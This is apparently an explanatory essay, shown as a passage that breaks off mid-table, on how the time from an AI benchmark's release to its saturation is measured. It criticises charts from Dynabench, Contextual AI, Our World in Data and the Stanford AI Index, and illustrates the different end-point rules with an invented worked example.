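# How long AI benchmarks last: datasets of the time from release to saturation

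## What a release-to-saturation interval is and how it is counted

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The items might be handwritten digits to recognise, questions about a passage of text or faults in a program to repair. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems get nearly every item right. Researchers can then no longer use it to tell which of them is better, so they move to a harder one. Many researchers think benchmarks now saturate much sooner after release than they used to.

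The best-known statement of the claim is in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a web platform where people keep adding harder examples to a test. It states that models used to take decades to surpass estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now routinely do so within a few years. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, an essay on language-model testing, gives figures to accompany the paper's chart. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (transcribing telephone conversations) took more than 20 years, while GLUE (a collection of English-language tasks) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions) took one to two years. Kiela and colleagues put GLUE at under a year.

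Newer versions of the claim go further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says in the summary of its technical chapter that tests meant to last for years are saturating in months. A few pages later, the chapter gives harder tests a useful life of "only a few years". In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, the host said that most benchmarks last months and the very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, estimated about two years for GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from the end of 2023. None of these statements specifies the event that ends the interval, and the interval's length depends heavily on which event is used.

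### Scores, baselines and ceilings

A leaderboard ranks the scores that different systems have reached on one benchmark. The best score up to a given date is the state of the art (SOTA), and the series of successive best scores is the benchmark's trajectory. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls this series the frontier envelope and computes it as a running maximum over all models, so it never falls when a weaker model is added.

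The newsletter Understanding AI gives part of the trajectory of top scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. When MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-3 led with 43.9%. By 2023, GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Random guessing earns 25% on this test, so the useful part of the scale begins there.

The human baseline is the score that researchers attribute to people on a benchmark, however they obtained it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) avoids human baselines because they are often missing or measured inconsistently. A baseline can also be below the maximum score. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about an earlier edition of the index, mentions benchmarks on which systems beat the human baseline while scoring under 90%.

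A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice. Even a perfect model may score below 100% because some test items carry the wrong answer, as *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out. The number of such items is rarely known. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks. The chart behind those numbers plots Precision@50, the share of bad questions among the 50 that a screening method ranked as most suspect. The 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is therefore not an error rate for the whole test.

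Researchers usually resort to a proxy for the ceiling. Ott and colleagues scale each trajectory to its last reported record, and Akhtar and colleagues take the highest score so far. Krakauer fits growth curves to the records and takes the level where they flatten, which is 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. For the programming test HumanEval, the same procedure gives 104%, which no system can score. Each of these curves is fitted to ten records or fewer.

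### Two dates, both of them chosen

The release-to-saturation interval is the time from a benchmark's release to the date it meets a chosen condition for saturation, called the end-point rule. Broadly, a benchmark is saturated when it no longer measures progress, but each compilation uses a different condition to decide when that has happened. The release date is also not entirely fixed.

A benchmark's start can plausibly be dated from the publication of its paper, the release of its data, or the first recorded result. Ott and colleagues start each trajectory at the first reported result. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (Kiela et al., 2023), which updates the *Dynabench* chart, starts from the best score in the benchmark's own paper.

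For the end there are four rules in use or within easy reach of the data.

- **Human-baseline rule.** The interval ends with the first score above the human baseline. This is the rule implied by "decades to a few years", and the charts of Kiela and colleagues and of Stanford HAI invite it. Akhtar and colleagues object that models above the human level can still differ reliably from one another, in which case the benchmark still works.
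- **Fixed-share rule.** The interval ends when the best score reaches a set fraction of the ceiling. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, use 80% accuracy and Krakauer uses anything above 90%. Both take the fraction from full marks, which spares them an estimate of the practical ceiling.
- **No-reliable-difference rule.** The interval ends when the gap between the leading models is small enough to be chance. Akhtar and colleagues work from this idea, comparing the best model with the fifth best, and turn it into a graded index.
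- **Last-record rule.** The interval ends at the most recent improvement in the state of the art. It needs no baseline, ceiling or statistics, but it works only in hindsight.

Some lists are looser than any of these. *Killed by LLM*, a public GitHub project, collects benchmarks that language-model systems have "largely solved" since 2018 (UMBC Center for AI, *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems*, 2025).

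### One invented benchmark, four intervals

Suppose a research group publishes a reading test of 1,000 questions in January 2018. Its paper gives a human baseline of 85% and a first model score of 52%. Fifty answers in the key are wrong, so the practical ceiling is 95%. The record scores are listed below, each with the fifth-best score on the same date.

| Date | Best score (%) | Fifth-best score (%) | Gap (points) | Smallest reliable gap (points) |
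|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 52.0 | none yet | – | – |
| July 2018 | 68.0 | 57.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| March 2019 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| November 2019 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| October 2020 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| June 2021 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| February 2022 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| September 2023 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The last column is the ordinary 95% margin for a difference between two scores. With the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ written as fractions, and *n* questions in the test, it is

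1.96 × √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n* ].

Under the human-baseline rule, the test saturates in November 2019, 22 months after release, when the top score reaches 86% and passes the human baseline of 85%. Under the fixed-share rule, with the threshold set at 95% of the ceiling, or 90.25%, it saturates after 33 months, with the record set in October 2020. The leading models become indistinguishable after 49 months, in February 2022, when the gap between them first drops below the margin of 2.2 points, to 1.7. The last record is set in September 2023, after 68 months.

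So the same scores yield intervals that differ by a factor of three, depending on how saturation is defined. If an old benchmark's saturation were dated by its last record score and a new one's by when scores reached the human baseline, the new benchmark would seem to have saturated much faster even if scores on both had risen identically.

The details of each rule also affect the interval. With Deveci and Ataman's 80% threshold, the test would have saturated in March 2019, after 14 months and before any model had matched the human baseline. If the research group had tested specialists and found a baseline of 92%, the human-baseline interval would have been 41 months instead of 22. The last-record rule would have given a saturation date of February 2022 if applied in December 2022, but the next record, nine months later, would have changed that date.

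The choice of start date affects the interval less than the choice of endpoint, but the effect is not always negligible. Suppose the data became available in April 2018 and the first leaderboard entry dates from July. The human-baseline interval is then 22, 19 or 16 months, depending on the start date. That six-month difference is over a quarter of the interval, but less than a tenth of the 68 months to the last record. The choice therefore matters most for short-lived benchmarks, as recent ones are said to be.

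### When a flat line is not saturation

A benchmark's scores can stop rising well below its ceiling. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes of a long halt: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the ceiling, which is the only one of the three that counts as saturation.

A benchmark stagnates when scores stop improving below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated if those scores are also close to the ceiling. If the five best models in the invented example had all scored about 70% in 2019, the no-reliable-difference rule alone would have ended the interval then, even though a new kind of model could have raised the scores again. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to apply because good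 estimates of noise and of the ceiling are scarce.

Sources classify ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, differently. The best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage point in 2022, which the Stanford HAI interview describes as saturation. Ott and colleagues, whose main data stop in mid-2021, had used ImageNet as their example of continuous growth.

A benchmark is abandoned when people stop reporting results on it. Ott and colleagues call a benchmark "disbanded" from the year after which no further results appear. High scores often lead to abandonment. Deveci and Ataman found that once a developer's models do well on a benchmark, its later models tend to appear on that benchmark less often or not at all. Krakauer's table of scores also has no results for late models on older tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The last-record rule does not distinguish abandonment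 from saturation. In the invented example, the lack of a new record after September 2023 might mean that 94.1% was as high as anyone could get, or that nobody tried again.

A benchmark is censored if it had not met the end-point rule when the compilers stopped collecting data. Only a minimum for its interval is known. For example, a benchmark released in January 2024 and still unsaturated in December 2025 has lasted at least 23 months.

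Of the 52 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's collection, 25 had never reached 80%, and 23 of those 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Averaging only the benchmarks that had reached 80% would leave these out, which can make recent intervals look shorter than they are.

### What the compilations contain

Most of the compilations behind the claim are score curves, and none lists intervals. Several use normalised scores, rescaled so that different benchmarks fit on one axis; the *Dynabench* chart, for instance, puts human performance at zero. To get an interval, a reader has to choose a rule for when it ends and read the dates off the curve. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) makes this easier for 12 benchmarks by tabulating Contextual AI's numbers, but only by calendar year.

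Akhtar and colleagues' study records how old each benchmark was and how saturated it looked at one moment, but not when it became saturated. A saturated benchmark's age is therefore an upper limit on its release-to-saturation interval, and an unsaturated benchmark's age is a lower limit.

| Compilation | Year | Benchmarks | Period | End-point rule | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiela and colleagues | 2021 | 6 | Late 1990s to about 2020 | Human baseline, implied | GLUE in the text; others from curves |
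| Ott and colleagues | 2022 | 3,765 | 2008 to mid-2021; data export July 2022 | None | From curves |
| Contextual AI, tabulated by Our World in Data | 2023, 2024 | 12 | 1998–2023 | Human baseline, implied | GLUE in the text; others from curves or yearly values |
| Deveci and Ataman | 2025 | 52 | Model reports to August 2025 | 80% accuracy | From developers' dated scores |
| Stanford HAI | 2026 | 11 | 2012–2025 | Human baseline, implied | From yearly best scores |
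| Krakauer | 2026 | 14, with curves for 5 | February 2019 to December 2025 | Above 90% | From curves |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 2026 | 60 | One snapshot; ages 1 to 114 months | No reliable difference | Upper or lower limits only |

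## Charts that score AI against human performance: Dynabench, Contextual AI and Our World in Data

Many versions of the claim go back to a chart on the first page of the *Dynabench* paper. It has six curves, for MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE. Kiela and colleagues set each benchmark's first score at minus one and human performance at zero, so all six curves start at the same height, and a curve crosses zero when a machine first outscores people. The curves for MNIST and Switchboard start in the 1990s and rise slowly, while those for GLUE and the two SQuAD versions start in 2016 or later and climb almost vertically.

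The "decades" in the claim thus rest on two curves, since ImageNet dates from 2009 and crossed zero within ten years. The three newest benchmarks also all test written English, whereas the older three use images or recorded speech, so nobody can separate the effect of the date from the effect of the subject using these six curves.

### An argument for tests that keep changing

Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to argue against fixed test sets. On their platform, a person writes an example meant to fool one of the best current models, and other people check that it is fair. Researchers use these examples to test models and train stronger ones, which become the targets in the next round. A test built this way should get harder as models improve, instead of becoming saturated like a fixed test.

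The paper reports results for four language tasks, including answering questions about a passage and detecting hate speech. Depending on the task, between 33% and 44% of the collected examples were confirmed model errors. Such examples cost more to collect. Kiela and colleagues estimated close to $1.00 per example for ANLI, an earlier dataset built by the same method, compared with about $0.50 and $0.64 for two fixed datasets of the same kind. They suggested that the extra cost could be worthwhile if changing tests last longer, but they had no data on how long such tests last. Two years later, Kiela and some of the platform's other developers published an update at the company Contextual AI, reporting that the platform's datasets were still far from solved.

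In the post that launched the platform, Kiela and colleagues said they started with language because that field suffered most from rapid saturation. The fast curves therefore come from the field where they already thought the problem was worst.

The paper has no methods section for the chart. It does not list the scores, name the source of each human baseline or define saturation. The only durations in the text are the decades, the few years and the figure for GLUE. The GLUE figure was a surprise because GLUE's creators had written in 2018 that the methods of the time could not solve it.

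### The formula and a worked example

Contextual AI's 2023 update explains how to calculate the curves:

normalised score = (*X* − Human) / |Start − Human|

*X* is any result on the benchmark and Human is the human baseline. Start is the score of the best model the benchmark's creators tested in their paper. The vertical bars make the denominator positive, so any score below the human baseline comes out negative.

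SuperGLUE, a harder collection of language tasks built to replace GLUE, is a convenient example. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that the best model was nearly 20 points below people when the benchmark came out. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 89.9 against a human baseline of 89.8, according to Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021). If the initial gap was 19 points, Start is 70.8 and the calculation is as follows.

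| SuperGLUE score | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 70.8 (Start) | −19.0 / 19 | −1 |
| 80.3 (halfway) | −9.5 / 19 | −0.5 |
| 89.8 (Human) | 0 / 19 | 0 |
| 89.9 (DeBERTa) | 0.1 / 19 | +0.005 |
| 100 (full marks) | 10.2 / 19 | +0.54 |

The formula only works if a higher score is better. Researchers usually report Switchboard results as word error rates, the number of transcription errors per hundred words spoken, so lower is better. Suppose the first system has an error rate of 20% and people have one of 6%. The formula then gives (20 − 6) / 14, or +1, which puts the worst system far above human level. A later system with an error rate of 5% beats people but gets −0.07. Reversing the numerator to Human − *X* fixes this, giving −1 and +0.07. Subtracting every error rate from 100 first has the same effect. Contextual AI does not mention either correction in its explanation, but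 anyone recalculating the Switchboard curve has to make one of them.

### What the scale hides

The scale hides how large the gap between AI and humans was at the start. For example, two tests might both have a human baseline of 90%, with the best model starting at 86% on one and 50% on the other. If scores on both rise by two points a year, models reach the baseline after two years on the first test and after twenty on the second. On the chart, the first curve is ten times as steep, even though scores rose at the same rate.

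A steep curve can therefore mean that models improved quickly or that they had little left to gain. On SuperGLUE, models improved quickly, closing a gap of nearly 20 points in little more than a year. For the other curves, a reader would need the original scores to tell which explanation applies.

The initial gap depends partly on when researchers built the test. Max Roser makes this point in an endnote to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), an essay that brought the chart to a much wider audience. He notes that systems for recognising handwriting and speech took more than a decade to approach human level, while later systems needed only a few years, but he warns against making too much of this. The curve for language understanding would look much slower if researchers had started comparing machines with people on it much earlier.

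This objection weakens some conclusions more than others. GLUE stopped being useful soon after its release, and that would be true even if a similar test had existed in 1998. The short interval matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on a new benchmark. But it is much weaker evidence that AI was improving faster in 2018 than in 1998, because models taking a 2018 test could build on the previous twenty years of progress.

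The choice of Start does not affect the interval under the human-baseline rule. If SuperGLUE's creators had tested only a weak model that scored 50, the curve would have had a different shape, but it would still have crossed zero when a model first scored above 89.8. The human baseline matters far more, because raising it by 0.2 points would have put DeBERTa below it, and later research has disputed several of these baselines. Scoring methods can also matter. Contextual AI notes that leaderboards supposedly reporting the same results had ranked language models very differently, and that tiny changes to a simple metric could have large effects.

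The chart is harder to read above zero because it does not mark each benchmark's maximum score. A perfect score is +0.54 on SuperGLUE, but it would be only +0.05 on a test where people score 99% and the first model scored 79%. A curve that flattens at +0.05 might therefore have reached its maximum or still have most of the distance above human level to go. Zero is the only line that means the same thing for every benchmark, so readers naturally treat it as the end point.

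### Six more benchmarks, tested differently

By 2023, Contextual AI considered the original chart hopelessly outdated. Its update added six benchmarks, all of them for language models:

- SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE
- MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scenario
- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems
- HumanEval, the programming test
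- BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection.

Contextual AI plotted these benchmarks on a separate chart, then on a combined chart with the original six. It described HellaSwag as basically solved and most of the others as rapidly approaching saturation. BIG-Bench Hard was the only one on which models were still comparatively far from human performance. Contextual AI concluded from the combined chart that benchmarks were still going from introduction to solution at a very different rate than before the "AI revolution".

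Researchers also tested models differently on the newer language benchmarks. For GLUE, they typically fine-tuned a model, training it further on examples from the benchmark's own training set. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they increasingly tested models without further training, either "few-shot", with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, or "zero-shot", with none. Contextual AI says this change made the newer curves slightly less steep.

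The difference between the two conditions could be large. On ANLI, where models judge whether one statement follows from another, Kiela and colleagues report that few-shot GPT-3 was barely above random guessing, which would score about 33% with three possible answers. The best trained models did better but still did not exceed 50% on the two later rounds.

The change therefore biases the comparison against finding that benchmarks are saturating faster. If researchers had fine-tuned models for HellaSwag and GSM8K as they did for GLUE, scores would probably have reached human level sooner, making the newer curves steeper.

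Another difference works in the opposite direction. Newer models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim version appeared in May 2024, describes cases where models scored high without the corresponding ability because they had accidentally been trained on the solutions. Contextual AI's chart does not correct for either effect, so the slopes of the old and new curves are only roughly comparable.

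### From benchmarks to capabilities

Roser's essay presented the original data as the progress of AI in five domains, from handwriting recognition to language understanding. In April 2024, Our World in Data replaced this with a chart of the 12 benchmarks in Contextual AI's update. It named each benchmark after a capability and multiplied the scale by 100, so curves start at −100 and human performance stays at zero.

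| Benchmark | Name on the chart |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwriting recognition |
| Switchboard | Speech recognition |
| ImageNet | Image recognition |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading comprehension |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions |
| GLUE | Language understanding |
| SuperGLUE | Nuanced language interpretation |
| MMLU | General knowledge tests |
| HellaSwag | Predictive reasoning |
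| GSM8K | Math problem-solving |
| HumanEval | Code generation |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complex reasoning |

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) lists these pairings and explains each one. The names help readers who don't know benchmarks such as HellaSwag, but they also change what those readers are likely to conclude.

DeBERTa scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE's fixed set of questions, narrowly passing the human baseline of 89.8. A curve labelled "SuperGLUE" shows only that result, but naming the curve after a skill suggests that AI is better than people at interpreting nuanced language in all kinds of texts and situations. Similarly, MNIST contains single handwritten digits, so a high score on it is little evidence of whether a system can read a doctor's letter, which most people would count as handwriting recognition.

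Kiela and colleagues had warned against this inference. Their paper cites experiments in which adding a sentence to a passage misled question-answering models and changing a single character misled text classifiers. They concluded that models with better-than-human scores were still far from human-like ability with language. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar objection to another such chart in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, published in her newsletter, aiguide. She objected that the claim in the headline rested on particular benchmarks.

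Naming a curve after a capability instead of a benchmark also distorts how long progress seems to have taken, because the curve starts only when the benchmark was released. The curve for "language understanding" begins with GLUE in 2018, so AI appears to have gone from nothing to human level in a year or two. Researchers had already been working on the problem for decades.

Roser writes that AI performs unevenly outside standardised tests, and adds in another endnote that models can fail in surprising ways. The reprint in the World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022) keeps the first warning but omits the endnotes, including the caution about the shortening intervals. Its heading describes AI's language and image recognition as "now comparable" to that of humans.

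Other outlets moved more directly from test scores to claims about abilities. ZME Science's *AI can now outperform humans in 5 key cognitive ways* presented the five domains as five kinds of cognition, although the article cautions that AI is not necessarily better than people at these tasks. Henshall (2023) wrote in TIME's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* that AI could now recognise images and speech better than humans, and did not refer to a benchmark.

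### A yearly record that stops in 2023

Our World in Data's yearly values are accurate enough for MNIST, where an error of several months hardly affects an interval of twenty years. The same error can greatly change the measured lifespan of a short-lived benchmark. A test released in January 2018 and passed in December 2019 lasted 23 months, but subtracting the years gives one year. Subtraction gives two years for a test that lasted 13 months, from December 2018 to January 2020.

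The data are also sparse before 2009. The Our World in Data metadata lists values for only four earlier years (1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006), then for every year from 2009 to 2023. The long, gentle slopes at the left of the chart therefore join very few points.

The series ends in 2023, so it omits the models that took most of the newer benchmarks past the human baseline. Our World in Data lists an update period of 365 days, but it last updated the chart on 2 April 2024 and had added no new data as of early December 2026. The chart's page gave the next expected update as 17 December 2026 when viewed on 17 November, and as 3 January 2027 when viewed on 3 December. Each date was exactly one month after the day of viewing, so the page probably generates it automatically rather than from a planned revision.

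The curves that end below zero are censored at 2023, so they don't show whether AI is still weak on those benchmarks today.

### From curves to intervals

Contextual AI wrote in 2023 that scientists and publications had adopted the original figure as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating. Kiela and colleagues had used it to show that benchmarks become saturated. When others summarised the curves in words, they changed both the durations and the number of benchmarks the durations were based on.

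In *Dynatask*, a paper about a tool for adding tasks to Dynabench, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) wrote that MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet took "several years" to saturate and that SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took "about a year". These durations differ from those in *Dynabench*, although four people, including Kiela, worked on both papers. "Several years" understates the two decades that MNIST took, and "about a year" is shorter than the "few years" that Kiela and colleagues gave for newer datasets in general.

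The *Dynabench* paper makes its "within a year" claim only about GLUE. *AI Model Evaluation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cites that paper but says "several major benchmarks" were solved within a year of release. The entry gives human-level performance by a model as an example of what "solved" means, which states a criterion for when a benchmark's life ends that Kiela and colleagues had only implied.

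Popular tables also gave the year AI matched human performance on each benchmark. One is Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans* (2024), an infographic from Visual Capitalist based on Contextual AI's data. Its chart rescales scores so that the first model is at 0% and human performance is at 100%. These percentages differ from the raw test scores, and 0% would correspond to about 71 out of 100 on SuperGLUE.

Subtracting each benchmark's publication year from the year in the table gives rough intervals, which can be set beside the statements in the papers.

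| Benchmark | Published | Thrush and colleagues | Matched humans, according to Voronoi | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | Several years | 2017 | 25 |
| MNIST | 1998 | Several years | 2018 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Several years | 2015 | 6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | About a year | 2018 | 2 |
| GLUE | 2018 | About a year | 2020 | 2 |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Not mentioned | 2023 | 4 |

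The time from a benchmark's release to AI matching human performance fell from over 20 years to about two, a drop too large for any plausible rounding error to explain. That time did not keep shrinking, however. HellaSwag took longer than GLUE or SQuAD 1.1, which fits Contextual AI's remark about few-shot testing, and the infographic lists GSM8K and HumanEval, both from 2021, as not yet matched. In these data, the large drop happened between the 1990s and the late 2010s, and the benchmarks added in 2023 provide no evidence of a further one.

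The GLUE row conflicts with statements by Kiela and colleagues and by Contextual AI that GLUE saturated within a year. If GLUE came out in 2018 and models first matched people in 2020, the interval was longer than 12 months whatever the exact dates. The row and the statements can both be right only if "saturated" meant something other than matching the human baseline, but Contextual AI explains saturation as systems starting to surpass human performance.

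The infographic's date for GLUE is probably too late. Researchers published SuperGLUE in 2019 as a longer-lasting replacement, which they would have had less reason to do if GLUE had had another year of useful life. Whoever compiled the table may have read the year off a curve with few points, where the first point clearly above the human-performance line can come well after the actual crossing. A one-year error would be trivial for MNIST, but it doubles the interval for GLUE.

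Contextual AI's claim that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE has a similar problem. VentureBeat reports that SuperGLUE was proposed in late 2019 and that models first beat its human baseline in early January 2021, at least a year later. GLUE's human baseline was beaten within a year, so by that measure SuperGLUE cannot have saturated faster.

The UK government report shifted the chart's emphasis from benchmarks to AI as a whole. It combines the six original benchmarks with newer ones, such as MMLU and the science questions of GPQA, under a heading that says general-purpose AI "has advanced increasingly rapidly". The report defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks and excludes those built for a single task. But the early records on MNIST and Switchboard came from systems built to read digits or transcribe speech. The slow curves on the left describe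 a different kind of system from the fast ones on the right, so the contrast between them cannot show that general-purpose AI sped up.

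## The AI Index: yearly scores as a percentage of the human baseline

Our World in Data's series ends in 2023, so more recent claims about saturation rely heavily on Stanford's AI Index. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions each include a chart summarizing AI scores against human baselines. The Index's wording about speed has also become stronger. Its 2023 edition reported that saturation was arriving faster, and its 2026 edition reported that tests were saturating "in months".

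### Where the scores come from

The AI Index team takes its scores from leaderboards, public repositories, and AI companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) names Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers, as one of the repositories. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions state that the team assumes companies report their own scores accurately.

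This assumption matters most when a score is close to the human baseline. On MMLU, the best score in the 2025 edition is 92.3%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, which is 2.5 points above the baseline of 89.8%. But Stanford HAI also reports that developers' MMLU scores have differed from academic researchers' scores by up to five points, and that some developers used prompting techniques that raised their scores. An error of that size could change the date when models passed the human baseline.

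Switching leaderboards can matter even more. GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that often require browsing the web and handling files. In the 2025 edition, the best GAIA score for 2024 is 65.1%, taken from the benchmark's own leaderboard. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI uses a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, and the curve rises from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% in September, a gain of more than 54 points in eight months. Measured from the earlier edition's 65.1%, the gain is only about nine points.

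### The same scores on two scales

For the summary chart, the team expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline:

scaled score = 100 × (best score of the year / human baseline)

One example is MMMU, a set of university-level questions that combine text and images. The 2025 edition lists a best score of 59.4% for 2023, from Google's Gemini, and 78.2% for 2024, from OpenAI's o1, against a human baseline of 82.6%. The last column below puts the same scores on the *Dynabench* scale, with the 2023 result as the starting point.

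| Result | MMMU score | AI Index scale | *Dynabench* scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, 2023 | 59.4% | 59.4 / 82.6 = 72% | −23.2 / 23.2 = −1 |
| Best model, 2024 | 78.2% | 78.2 / 82.6 = 95% | −4.4 / 23.2 = −0.19 |
| Human baseline | 82.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Full marks | 100% | 121% | +0.75 |

The charts look so different because they use different scales. On the AI Index chart, MMMU starts nearly three-quarters of the way up to the human line and rises fairly gently. On the *Dynabench* chart, it would start at the bottom, like every other benchmark, and cover 81% of the distance to the human line in a year. The AI Index scale has the advantage of showing the size of the initial gap.

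The formula doesn't correct for guessing, however. Random answers score 25% on MMLU, which the formula converts to 28% of human performance, but a model that knows nothing scores roughly zero on a test that requires it to write a working program. Two curves can therefore start at different heights even if neither model has any of the relevant ability.

The scale does not affect when a curve crosses the human baseline. Both formulas put that baseline at a score of 82.6% on MMMU, so both give the same interval under the human-baseline rule. When compilations disagree about a crossing date, something other than the scale must be the cause. For example, the AI Index dates the crossing on SQuAD 1.1 to 2017, while Voronoi's table dates it to 2018. The difference may come from the scores, the baselines or how the dates were read.

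### Which people set the baseline

The 82.6% baseline for MMMU is the score of a "medium" human expert, but Stanford HAI's 2026 chart for MMMU uses the best expert's score, 88.6%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6%, the highest of any 2025 model with a stated release month. That is 106% of the medium expert's score and 99% of the best expert's. MMMU was therefore saturated in 2025 by the medium-expert baseline, but models had still not reached the best expert's score in February 2026, when the top score was 88.2%.

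The benchmark appendix in Stanford HAI's full 2026 report gives the sources of the models' scores but does not list the human baselines. Anyone recalculating the summary chart has to collect the baselines from the individual benchmark charts, where some are missing.

The percentage also depends on how much time people are allowed. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended tasks in AI research. With two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. On the AI Index scale, that would be 400% at two hours and 50% at 32 hours.

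A benchmark can also be far from saturated when a model beats the human baseline, if the people worked under a tight time limit. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit, and the best model scored 57.7%. The model reached 107% of the human baseline but still got 42% of the questions wrong.

### 2023: many flat benchmarks, but no intervals

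Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* states that benchmarks are saturating increasingly quickly. Its evidence is a chart of 23 benchmarks showing each one's relative improvement since launch and over the past year. The median improvement was 42.4% since launch but only 4% in the past year, when 16 of the 23 improved by less than 5%. The chart omits SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 because nobody had set a new record on either.

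This is reasonable evidence that scores on many benchmarks had levelled off by 2022, but it does not show that newer benchmarks saturated faster after release than older ones. That comparison requires the time from release to saturation for both groups, which the page does not give.

Relative improvements are also hard to compare. On VoxCeleb, a test of recognising speakers by voice, the best error rate fell from 0.38% to 0.1% in a year. This cut errors by 74% but raised accuracy by less than 0.3%, from 99.62% to 99.9%. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote against using the chart to compare benchmarks.

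### 2024: the benchmarks that the team dropped

A year later, the team removed many benchmarks from the chapter because they were saturated. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* lists 15 of them, with each one's release year and improvement since 2022.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Improvement since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Summarising text | 2003 | None |
| PubMed | Summarising text | 2008 | None |
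| ImageNet | Classifying images | 2009 | 1.54% |
| STL-10 | Generating images | 2011 | None |
| SST-5 | Judging sentiment | 2013 | None |
| MPII | Estimating human poses | 2014 | None |
| Cityscapes | Dividing street scenes into regions | 2016 | 0.23% |
| Kinetics-400 | Recognising activities in video | 2017 | None |
| VQA | Answering questions about images | 2017 | None |
| VoxCeleb | Recognising speakers | 2017 | None |
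| Kinetics-600 | Recognising activities in video | 2018 | None |
| Kinetics-700 | Recognising activities in video | 2019 | None |
| Kvasir-SEG | Outlining features in medical images | 2019 | 1.90% |
| aNLI | Choosing likely explanations | 2019 | None |
| SuperGLUE | Understanding English | 2019 | None |

This table can't show whether benchmark lifespans have shortened, because the AI Index dropped all 15 benchmarks in the same edition. Subtracting the release year from 2024 gives 21 years for arXiv, 15 for ImageNet and five for SuperGLUE, but newer benchmarks would have lower figures even if benchmarks had always lasted equally long.

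The AI Index also removed some of these tests long after models had beaten people on them. According to Stanford HAI, models did so in 2015 on ImageNet and in 2021 on aNLI. The 2024 summary chart still included both, along with SuperGLUE and VQA, even though the team had dropped them from the rest of the chapter.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that some of the flat results may also reflect stagnation or abandonment. In a footnote, it lists four more benchmarks that it dropped because of saturation, a lack of new records or a loss of interest. One was Procgen, a collection of video games for testing AI agents. Its last record in the AI Index was 0.57 on a normalised scale, in 2022, which suggests that agents still had a lot of room to improve.

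Of the 18 benchmarks that the 2024 edition newly featured, 13 dated from 2023 and five from 2021. Nine of the 15 benchmarks it dropped used images or video, but only four of the new ones were built around images. Most of the other new ones tested language, reasoning, programming or the ability to act as an agent. Because the two groups differ in both date and subject, comparing them can't separate the effects of the two, as with the *Dynabench* chart.

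### 2025: large gains in the first year

The first highlight of the 2025 chapter is the claim that AI "masters new benchmarks faster than ever". The evidence is the gain between 2023 and 2024 on three benchmarks released in 2023.

| Benchmark | Best score, 2023 | Best score, 2024 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
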